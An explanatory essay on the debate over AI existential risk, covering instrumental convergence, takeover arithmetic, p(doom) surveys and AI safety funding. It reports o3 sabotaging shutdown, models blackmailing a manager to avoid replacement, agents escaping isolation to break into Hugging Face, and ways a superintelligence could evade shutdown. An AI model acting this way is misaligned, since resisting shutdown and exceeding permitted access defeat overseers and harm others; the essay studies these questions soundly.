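According to IT Home, Pinker does take some dangers seriously, including bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents, and admits that he did not foresee how recklessly companies would release their products. He wants careful engineering with independent oversight, and thinks talk of doom does nothing to help achieve this. He continued the argument on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay that distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

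### Why would a machine seek power?

A highly intelligent machine might have no desire to dominate people. A discussion thread, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, quotes Pinker mocking the idea that a tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Yann LeCun argues that evolution had to build the desire to dominate into social animals such as chimpanzees and wolves. Orangutans are also intelligent, he says, but they live mostly alone and lack this desire. On this view, engineers could leave it out of a machine.

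Commenters on the thread answered with instrumental convergence, Bostrom's claim that power is useful for almost any goal. In 2021 the researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of this claim mathematically. In a simplified version, an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal is random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to rank highest, so staying on is best for three goals out of four, even if the agent has no drive for power or survival. If staying on offers 99 outcomes, the share rises to 99%.

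The theorem proves less than people sometimes claim, because developers don't pick goals at random, trained systems are not perfect optimisers, and staying switched on is very different from overthrowing a government. An agent also has to compare a takeover with cooperation. Suppose a successful takeover would give it everything it wants, a failed one nothing, and cooperation 90% of what it wants. A takeover is then worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 90%. If cooperation gives it just 10%, any chance above 10% is enough. A powerful system whose goal people would never allow therefore has good reason to attempt a takeover, while a robot that wants one cup of coffee has little. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reaches a similar conclusion, that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power than about agents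 in general.

LeCun's comparison with animals also fits language models badly. The models didn't evolve, but they learned from text written by humans, who did, and much of that text is about people scheming for power. Mounk mentions the suggestion that AI systems may pick up ideas from stories about machines taking over. If so, the films Kaplan blames for the fear could add to the danger.

Tests could narrow this dispute. Researchers can give a system a long-term goal and a chance to gain resources or avoid shutdown without being told to, then see what it does when it has no sign of being watched. If more capable systems turned down such chances more reliably, that would support LeCun's view. But a capable system may recognise that it is being tested, in which case its good behaviour would be weak evidence.

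### Could people stop it in time?

Other critics grant that a superintelligence might have hostile goals but expect people to stop it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes Pinker's advice to anyone worried about a doomsday computer: "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and would turn off the computers. Blake Richards and colleagues argued instead, in 2023, that a superintelligence would want to preserve people because it would depend on them for energy and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen.

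Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks into what they call the checkpoints argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to:

- build it
- give up control of the resources it runs on
- automate the whole economy
- let it have weapons of mass destruction
- fail to shut it down

Since people could intervene at any of these points, disaster seems to require a long run of mistakes. If each of five safeguards failed independently one time in five, all five would fail about once in 3,000 cases. But the failures may not be independent, because a system that deceives its overseers could defeat several safeguards at once, and so could a race in which every company is afraid to stop.

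Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. They argue that it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and store copies of itself elsewhere. It could also become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause great damage. This reasoning won't persuade Pinker, who doubts that a machine so superior at everything is possible. Copies would also need computers to run on, and the largest models need data centres, which are hard to hide.

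Refusing to build the machine is more promising, in their view, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree to stop. New models often show abilities that their developers didn't predict, and no leading laboratory joined the pause of 2023. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for that pause.)

Both sides can cite events from 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and according to Singal, OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it, so Schmidt was too confident that people would notice. In September, OpenAI decided not to release its newest model because of safety concerns, which shows that a company can stop at a checkpoint, although it had already built the model. Unannounced drills would provide better evidence. An outside team could plant a misbehaving agent in a laboratory's systems, measure how long the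 staff took to find it, and see whether managers would halt profitable work.

### A normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a capable system would quickly gain power over anything important. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the slow adoption of those products. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be at least as slow where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are strict.

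One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a program that American hospitals bought to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. The program had learned to use whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as a clue, so in testing it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew. They think failures like this will make institutions keep people in charge, and that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI.

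In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys the world to make more of them. They argue that a system that took instructions so literally would fail at much smaller tasks first, so nobody would trust it with large ones. They recommend ordinary defences, such as audits, restricted access and automatic cut-offs, and oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies because they think this would create single points of failure.

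Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in July 2025 with "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". They argued that chatbots spread faster than electricity because nobody has to rebuild a factory to use one. Doctors and lawyers had started consulting them without waiting for institutional approval. More importantly, an AI company can use its own systems for research as soon as they work, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't delay recursive self-improvement. They worried less about a machine that takes instructions too literally than about one that understands people well and is waiting to make Bostrom's treacherous turn. A trial period in small jobs wouldn't expose such a machine.

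In a joint statement that November, the two teams agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger systems arrived, and that a strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed in the near future. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded more here than their title suggests, though they still doubted that strong AGI would arrive soon. Much of their reassurance therefore depends on when it arrives.

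The two teams still disagree about how much AI can speed up AI research, and about whether superhuman ability would bring much power. On the second question, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If it clearly does, slow-moving institutions will seem to offer much less protection.

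### The missing evidence

Many critics want to see proof. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Chilson (2026) replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and says their book offers only thought experiments. Pinker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), complains of a long chain of abstract reasoning that adds one dubious assumption after another.

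El Louadi develops this complaint into a two-level ranking of risks. He puts those he considers observable, such as job losses, bias and the concentration of power, above misaligned superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, for which he finds no evidence. He argues that after sixty years without any, people should lower their estimate of the likelihood of a near-term catastrophe.

Missing evidence counts against a theory, but how much depends on what the theory predicted. Suppose someone gives the doomers' theory a 50% chance of being right and thinks that, if it were right, there was a 90% chance of clear signs by 2025. If none appeared, their estimate should fall from 50% to about 9%. If the chance of signs by then was only 10%, because the AI of the time was too weak, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. Most doomers expected the decisive signs only from far more capable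 systems, which makes their theory harder to refute but also gives sceptics less reason to believe it.

His two levels are also less distinct than he makes them. His figure for job losses, more than 300 million jobs "at risk", is itself a forecast. He considers sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users, evidence against the doomers, because a flatterer is the opposite of a cold machine pursuing its own plans. But developers produced flatterers unintentionally, by rewarding answers that people liked. A doomer would call this a harmless case of the problem they fear.

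El Louadi proposes a fair test of self-improvement. If AI were taking over its own development, each advance should need less human effort and computing power than the last. By his account, laboratories were instead spending more and more. Anthropic's AI now writes most of the company's code, but this doesn't meet his test unless each advance also needs less of both.

### Crash tests or warnings?

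Since 2025, researchers and companies have reported many cases of AI systems acting against instructions. Palisade Research, a California group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite explicit instructions to allow it. In an Anthropic test set in a fictional firm, many models from several companies tried to blackmail a manager after learning that he planned to replace them.

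Doomers see this as instrumental convergence. Nobody trained o3 to value its own survival, but it couldn't finish the problems if it was shut down. They interpret the attack on Hugging Face similarly. As Mounk describes it, the agents left their isolated environment to look for ways to do better on a test. Breaking in was only a means to a higher score. On this view, such failures will become more dangerous as systems become more capable, and punishing the failures may just teach systems to hide them.

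Others attribute this behavior to bad instructions and weak security. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that the models in Palisade's test were confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told the models that shutdown took priority, the sabotage disappeared in the models they tried. Palisade later found that clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it in every model.

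In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, Hanania (2026) compares most of the alarming incidents to removing a car's seatbelts, airbags and brake sensors, then concluding from the crash results that cars are inherently unsafe. He adds that dangerous technologies usually show their risks quickly, as cars and aeroplanes did when they began killing people. The car comparison fits the blackmail test, which researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour, but it fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because the agents got past barriers that OpenAI had meant to work and damaged another company.

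The two readings lead to different predictions. If these are ordinary security failures, better training and isolation should make them rarer even as the systems improve, and a fix that works in one setting should mostly work in others. If the doomers are right, the failures should keep returning in new forms, especially where nobody is checking. The record is still short, and companies have changed their models and tests too often for it to show a clear trend.

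Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, offer some evidence on why the two sides draw different lessons. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American interview series, said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones by other speakers. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible.

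The researchers traced these conflicts to the premises behind them. About 40% of the underlying disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts and 11% values. Facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the disagreements. Optimists tended to treat AI as a designed object whose makers can anticipate its behaviour, while pessimists saw it as a process that produces abilities and failures nobody foresaw. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore accept the same account of the Hugging Face attack, but the optimist will blame the design and the pessimist will expect something worse next time.

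The podcast's host chooses his guests, so they are not a representative sample of experts, and the language models may have extracted some arguments incorrectly. However, two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as perpetual motion. He and LeCun agree about what AI can do today, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects abilities to grow gradually, with defences growing alongside them. He predicts that people will have AI assistants that block manipulative messages from other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy answers, much as Bengio and Hinton did about jet engines, that an existential failure leaves nobody to learn from it. Researchers can observe whether abilities grow gradually,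 but they can study recovery only from failures that people survive. A good record with small accidents would therefore reassure LeCun much more than Yampolskiy.

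## What do experts' estimates of doom show?

Yann LeCun puts his p(doom) below 0.01%, while Roman Yampolskiy puts his at 99% or more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists other well-known estimates: more than 95% from Yudkowsky, more than 80% from Dan Hendrycks, 70% from Daniel Kokotajlo, 50% from Hinton, 20% from Bengio, 10 to 25% from Amodei and 10 to 20% from Musk. Most AI researchers never announce an estimate, so such lists are a poor guide to what the profession thinks.

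The figures are also less certain than they look. In 2024 Hinton said his own impression was above 50%, but he gave 10 to 20% because others he respected were less worried. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

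### Asking the profession

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016, 352 people answered, or 21% of those it contacted. In 2022 it got 738 answers, a response rate of 17%. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), drew on six conferences and journals and got 2,778 answers, a response rate of about 15%. Its questions were nearly identical to those in the earlier surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so readers can compare the results.

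One question asks respondents to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. The worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the median respondent gave it 5% in each of the first three waves. In 2022 AI Impacts added a more direct question about the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the mean in 2023 was 16.2%. When the researchers asked other respondents about only the next 100 years, the median was still 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

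A few high answers can pull the mean well above the median. Suppose seven researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, and the mean is 14%. If the most worried researcher says 95% instead of 60%, the mean rises to 19% and the median doesn't change. IFLScience called the survey's 5% a mean, which hides how alarmed a large minority of the respondents were. Roughly 40 to 50% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave a figure of at least 10%.

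The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean makes more sense for an outsider who can't tell which of the seven is right and gives each an equal chance. But it gives someone who answered 60% without much thought the same weight as someone who had studied the question for years.

The wording also made a difference. Some of the 2023 respondents were asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control future AI systems, and their median was 10%, double the median for the version that didn't mention control. These answers are inconsistent, because any catastrophe caused by a loss of control over AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, but with hundreds of people in each group, chance is an unlikely explanation. The mention of losing control probably brought a vivid story to mind. If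 a few words can change the median this much, the respondents' opinions were not very firm.

Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a later survey, from December 2024. A quarter of its respondents put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, half at 10% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more. Hanania doesn't name the survey, but the date fits AI Impacts' fourth wave. If it is that survey, the median may have doubled to 10% since 2023, or the figures may come from the question about losing control, whose median was already 10%. Hanania concludes that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus but that this field has none. Researchers may agree more about what to do. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned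 wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

### Who answers

Around 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not reply. If a fifth of all researchers were seriously alarmed and twice as likely as their colleagues to answer, they would make up a third of the sample. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and revealing little about the subject in its invitations. Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics have underestimated the method. These precautions should help, but nobody knows what those who did not reply think.

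Surveys with less careful recruitment show how large the effect can be. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put a similar question to several groups. Their paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, gives a 31% chance that superhuman AI turns out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The average for "extremely bad" alone was 24% among people at a conference on AGI and 8% among the most cited AI authors. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience averaged 50.5% before anyone had spoken. People who choose to attend such an event are not a representative sample. The organisers also asked about "unimpeded" AI development, which AI Impacts had not.

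### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates. The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but also doctoral students and safety researchers on a Cambridge fellowship. Only 111 people, about 10%, replied. Of the respondents, two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

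Their opinions formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a badly behaved one, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted AGI to come later. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one person named the belief that people can turn AIs off, and another named the belief that AI will someday act to destroy humanity. Yet 77% of respondents, including some of the 42% who thought AGI was too far away to worry about, agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

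Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms. Some 63% had never heard of Bostrom's instrumental convergence or knew only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. Respondents who knew such terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it.

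Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that the risks are overstated, and the correlation can't show who is right. It accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23 squared). The ten or so safety researchers in the sample, who knew the vocabulary and were much more worried than everyone else, could alone produce a correlation of that size. People who fear AI also have more reason to read about the danger than people who find the idea silly. Believers in astrology know more astrological terms than most astronomers, but that isn't evidence for astrology. LeCun knows the doomers' arguments well from years of disputing them with Russell and Bengio, and he still rejects them.

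Field's own experiment also suggests that ignorance isn't the main cause of scepticism. Participants read either a short passage by Russell or a short, ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. Neither changed their opinions much. If ignorance were the main cause, Russell's passage should have alarmed more of them, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test. The most worried respondents also had gaps in their knowledge, as they knew slightly less than others about practical machine learning.

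### Specialists against superforecasters

People who know a subject well may not be good at predicting it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 specialists in various dangers and 89 superforecasters. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The gap hardly narrowed, even though participants argued online in teams for months and the organisers offered prizes for persuasive reasoning.

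The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 worried specialists and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. One of the best tests they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. They expected that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point.

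The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI would severely harm humanity, for example by causing a collapse in population or wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how fast AI would change the world, and the sceptics expected people to have time to adapt.

The superforecasters' record on AI gives some reason to discount their low figure. In the 2022 tournament, they expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025. But the two groups were about equally accurate on the questions that had been resolved by then, and a closer forecast about a mathematics contest doesn't show that someone is right about extinction. Superforecasters also apparently think serious harm from AI is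 likely, though they find extinction much harder to believe in. In a survey of May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 62%.

### Building a p(doom)

A forecaster can make that step explicit by splitting p(doom) into parts, as Carlsmith did with his six claims. Growiec and Prettner, two economists, use four probabilities:

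- p₁, that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people arrives within a chosen period
- p₂, that such AI, once it exists, takes over the important decisions
- p₃, that an AI which has taken over has goals incompatible with human flourishing
- p₄, that an AI which began with good goals can't correct them when circumstances change or mistakes come to light

There are two routes to disaster. In one, the AI is misaligned from the start. In the other, it starts well but goes wrong later, and by then nobody can correct it. Adding them gives

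p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Someone with no idea of the answers might set all four probabilities at 50%. The first route then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, and the second has 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. The total is about 19%, close to Bengio's figure. Setting all four at 40% gives a total of 10%, and setting them at 60% gives 30%. The result triples, though few people could defend choosing 60% over 40% for any of these questions.

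People can also reach nearly the same total for different reasons. In one of Growiec and Prettner's cases, such AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of being misaligned if it does, and a 50% chance of being impossible to correct if it starts out aligned, for a total of 19.5%. Someone who holds this view should mainly want people to keep control of decisions. For the person who said 50% throughout, perfect alignment at the start would lower the total less than expected, from 19% to 12.5%, because more systems would start out aligned and could go wrong later.

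Growiec and Prettner chose inputs that roughly reproduce the total risk estimates of Yudkowsky, LeCun and others, and they warn readers not to attribute the inputs to those people. As far as they know, nobody has asked experts for the four probabilities. The formula also leaves out deliberate misuse and accidents, so they think the total risk is higher than it implies. A longer chain of steps can also make the estimate too low, because each extra step multiplies the result by a number below one, and people who haven't fully imagined the earlier steps coming true tend to set the later probabilities too low.

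### Different dooms

Even one forecaster's "doom" can cover several outcomes. The safety researcher Paul Christiano is usually listed as having a p(doom) of 50%, but in 2023 he published separate figures for what might happen within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future, a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and a 20% chance that most people would die.

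Another survey used a much lower threshold. More than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, counting anything that killed over a million people or cost over $100 billion, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* A bad enough cyberattack could meet the second condition without killing anyone. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet instead asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80%, others called the evidence very weak, and a third group said people know far too little to make an estimate, as Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports.

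The time span of an estimate is easily misreported. Evan Hubinger spoke of a chance above 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. A summary above the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", although the article itself gave the correct time span. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but then wrote that he meant by 2030. If the danger were spread evenly over the ten years, a 10% chance by 2036 would be about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

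Many estimates also don't specify how people will respond to the danger. The MIT figure is for a future with no further safeguards. A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists may be counting on governments to ban or restrict the technology. A low estimate from such an optimist is not an argument against restrictions, because it depends on governments imposing them.

### Are the numbers fit for policy?

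Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object even to a well-defined estimate. In a July 2024 essay, "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", they argue that a forecaster needs either a reference class or a reliable theory to justify a probability. A reference class is a set of similar past cases, such as the millions of accidents a car insurer can consult. A reliable theory might be the physics astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither, so in their view the estimates are guesses expressed as numbers. Shendruk makes a similar complaint about Hubinger's 10%, which she thinks makes a wild claim seem authoritative.

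A good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, because very small probabilities are hard to check. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each 0.1%, and none happens. The chance of that outcome was 37% by the first forecaster's estimates and 90% by the second's. The evidence therefore favours the second by only about five to two, though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. There can be no second trial for extinction. As Growiec and Prettner note, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also have a reason to forecast optimistically, since they can't collect points for correctly predicting extinction.

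Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, goes further, telling Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim, or else it resembles a religious argument. That is a fair criticism of a bare percentage, but less fair when the forecaster also says which events would change it, as the 22 people in the 2023 experiment did.

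Defenders of p(doom) reply that people who refuse to give a number still have to judge the risk. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance that AI kills everyone. At $10 million a life, somewhat less than American regulators use, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of extinction is above about 1 in 170,000. An official who rejects it has in effect decided that the chance is lower than that, or that the rule wouldn't work. Growiec and Prettner decline to predict p(doom) for a related reason. They ask how much risk a government acting for everyone should accept in return for faster growth, and conclude that even a low probability justifies large spending on safety.

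This arithmetic is weak because it assumes that the rule halves the risk, which is as much a guess as p(doom). With stakes that large, almost any guess will justify almost any expense, including precautions against dangers that nobody takes seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer measures worth having whether the risk is large or tiny, such as requiring companies to report incidents and protecting whistleblowers. These measures are cheap enough that nobody needs to settle on a p(doom) to support them. A ban on superintelligence is different, because it could deprive the world of cures and wealth for as long as it lasted. Someone who opposes the ban because the danger is too small has estimated the danger, and it is fair to ask them for that estimate.

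## Who funds the warnings, and who gains from them?

People who distrust high estimates of p(doom) often ask who pays the organisations that publicise them. The money has come mostly from a few people who grew rich on software and cryptocurrency, and there was little of it before 2021. Some of the same people also funded the first laboratories that set out to build AGI, which makes it harder to say who gains from the fear.

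### From $10 million to a billion a year

Galef (2015) announced the field's first famous gift in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*: Musk would give the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute had raised $201,329 in 2014, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. The filings show $2.1 million in contributions for 2015 and between $2.3 million and $3.3 million in each of the next three years, so Musk's money probably arrived in instalments.

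Most of it went to academics. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* counts 37 projects, including a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under human control. The Oxford and Cambridge institutes described earlier shared £1 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, added about $1.2 million to the programme. Its reasons, given in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, were that machines might match people at a wide range of mental tasks this century, and that this carried a risk of misuse or catastrophic accidents. Even so, the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole field spent only about $9 million in 2017.

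The largest single gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The makers of a joke currency called Shiba Inu had sent him a vast number of coins unasked, and he gave many of them away. The Future of Life Institute recorded $670.5 million in contributions that year, nearly 1,400 times as much as in 2020, and lost $123.6 million on assets it sold. In 2022 it passed $372.7 million to other charities and lost another $150.8 million on its investments, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*, which do not name the charities. By the end of that year it had $11.6 million left.

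Part of the gift has probably stayed with a foundation linked to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 record $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the institute's executive director, and one donor supplied 99% of the year's revenue. The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million given to other charities and $5.8 million spent on media and outreach. The grants it lists publicly for that year total only $7.1 million. According to the institute's *Finances*, Buterin has no say in its decisions, and it refuses money from governments and from any company trying to build AGI, including Musk's.

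Jaan Tallinn, who helped found that institute and the Cambridge centre, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund distributed $35 million in 2025, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classes 86% of it as AI funding. Tallinn's stated priorities include off switches, speed limits for AI development and liability laws.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, briefly looked likely to outspend all the other funders. In February 2022 he launched the Future Fund, aiming to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, with AI among its main concerns. It had committed about $160 million across all its causes when FTX collapsed in November, after customers tried to withdraw deposits that the company had secretly used elsewhere. The fund's staff resigned together. Grantees lost money they had planned on, and FTX's bankruptcy lawyers asked some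 of them to account for what they had already received, including the Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million. Bankman-Fried is serving 25 years for fraud. His downfall damaged effective altruism's reputation just before ChatGPT made the movement's views on AI newsworthy.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and now gives far more than the other private funders. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new specialists in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, and it expects to pass $1 billion for the year. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving says it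 is moving quickly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years. It has cut the number of people who must approve a grant, and it agreed to give $10 million to an institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation.

Governments have contributed less than their speeches might suggest. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Canada budgeted C$50 million for a similar body, and Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million in 2024. Adding these sums would not show how much was spent on the risk of an AI takeover, because the institutes also work on cyberattacks, fraud and other unrelated problems. Britain's institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, now runs a £27 million fund for alignment research, with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others.

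The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives a rough total for private giving, with estimates of what each main funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. It comes from Manifund, a website that lets donors pay for AI safety projects directly.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
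| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Others | 17 | 98 |
| Total | about 566 | about 1,850 |

"Somewhat over half a billion dollars" is a fair description of the total for 2025, although that total counts some money twice, because some funders give to each other, and omits the Future of Life Institute. The figure for 2026 is much less certain. Longview has removed its $200 million target from its website, and by November the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its grants for this work.

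Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion that year, mostly in data centres and equipment, up from $410 billion. That is about $390 for every dollar that private donors expected to spend on AI safety. The warnings are clearly the less well-funded side of the industry, though this comparison somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, since the data centres also serve ordinary customers and the AI companies pay for their own safety teams.

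### Half a billion dollars?

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt reviewed what she calls the year of AI panic in Techdirt's *2023*. She estimated that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars since 2014 on an "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem, and argued that this money explained how a fringe belief had reached parliaments and front pages. She based the estimate on the funders' websites and two public lists of donations.

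The grant records roughly support her total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports giving about $76 million by the end of 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants, gave $5 million to $6 million a year at its peak, and only part of the Future Fund's $160 million went to AI. Open Philanthropy would therefore have had to give roughly $350 million over nine years, which is plausible, since it committed $168 million in the tenth. The exact sum depends on which grants are counted. In 2019, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to found a centre at Georgetown University that mostly studies technology and national security.

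However, she wrongly claimed that Musk supplied nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's funds. In an earlier article for Techdirt, she had cited a 2021 budget of €4 million, of which €3.5 million came from Musk's foundation. But the institute's American filing for that year shows $670.5 million in contributions. Musk's $10 million and his €3.5 million together make up about 2% of everything it received between 2014 and 2024. She also left out Buterin's gift, which was larger than the half billion she had counted.

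Steven Pinker said the half billion dollars could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria, at about $5,000 each. His comparison assumes that research on AI risk prevents almost nothing, which is the point in dispute. Weiss-Blatt's figure is also out of date, since Coefficient committed more than that in 2024 and 2025 alone. If money explains the influence of the warnings, it explains their influence in 2026 better than in 2023. When Hinton left Google and the three laboratory heads signed the statement on extinction in 2023, the charity sector funding this work was still fairly small, and none of the four needed a grant.

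### How fear helped to found the laboratories

In the 2024 Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that no group has done more to speed up the race to AGI than the people who say it will kill everyone.

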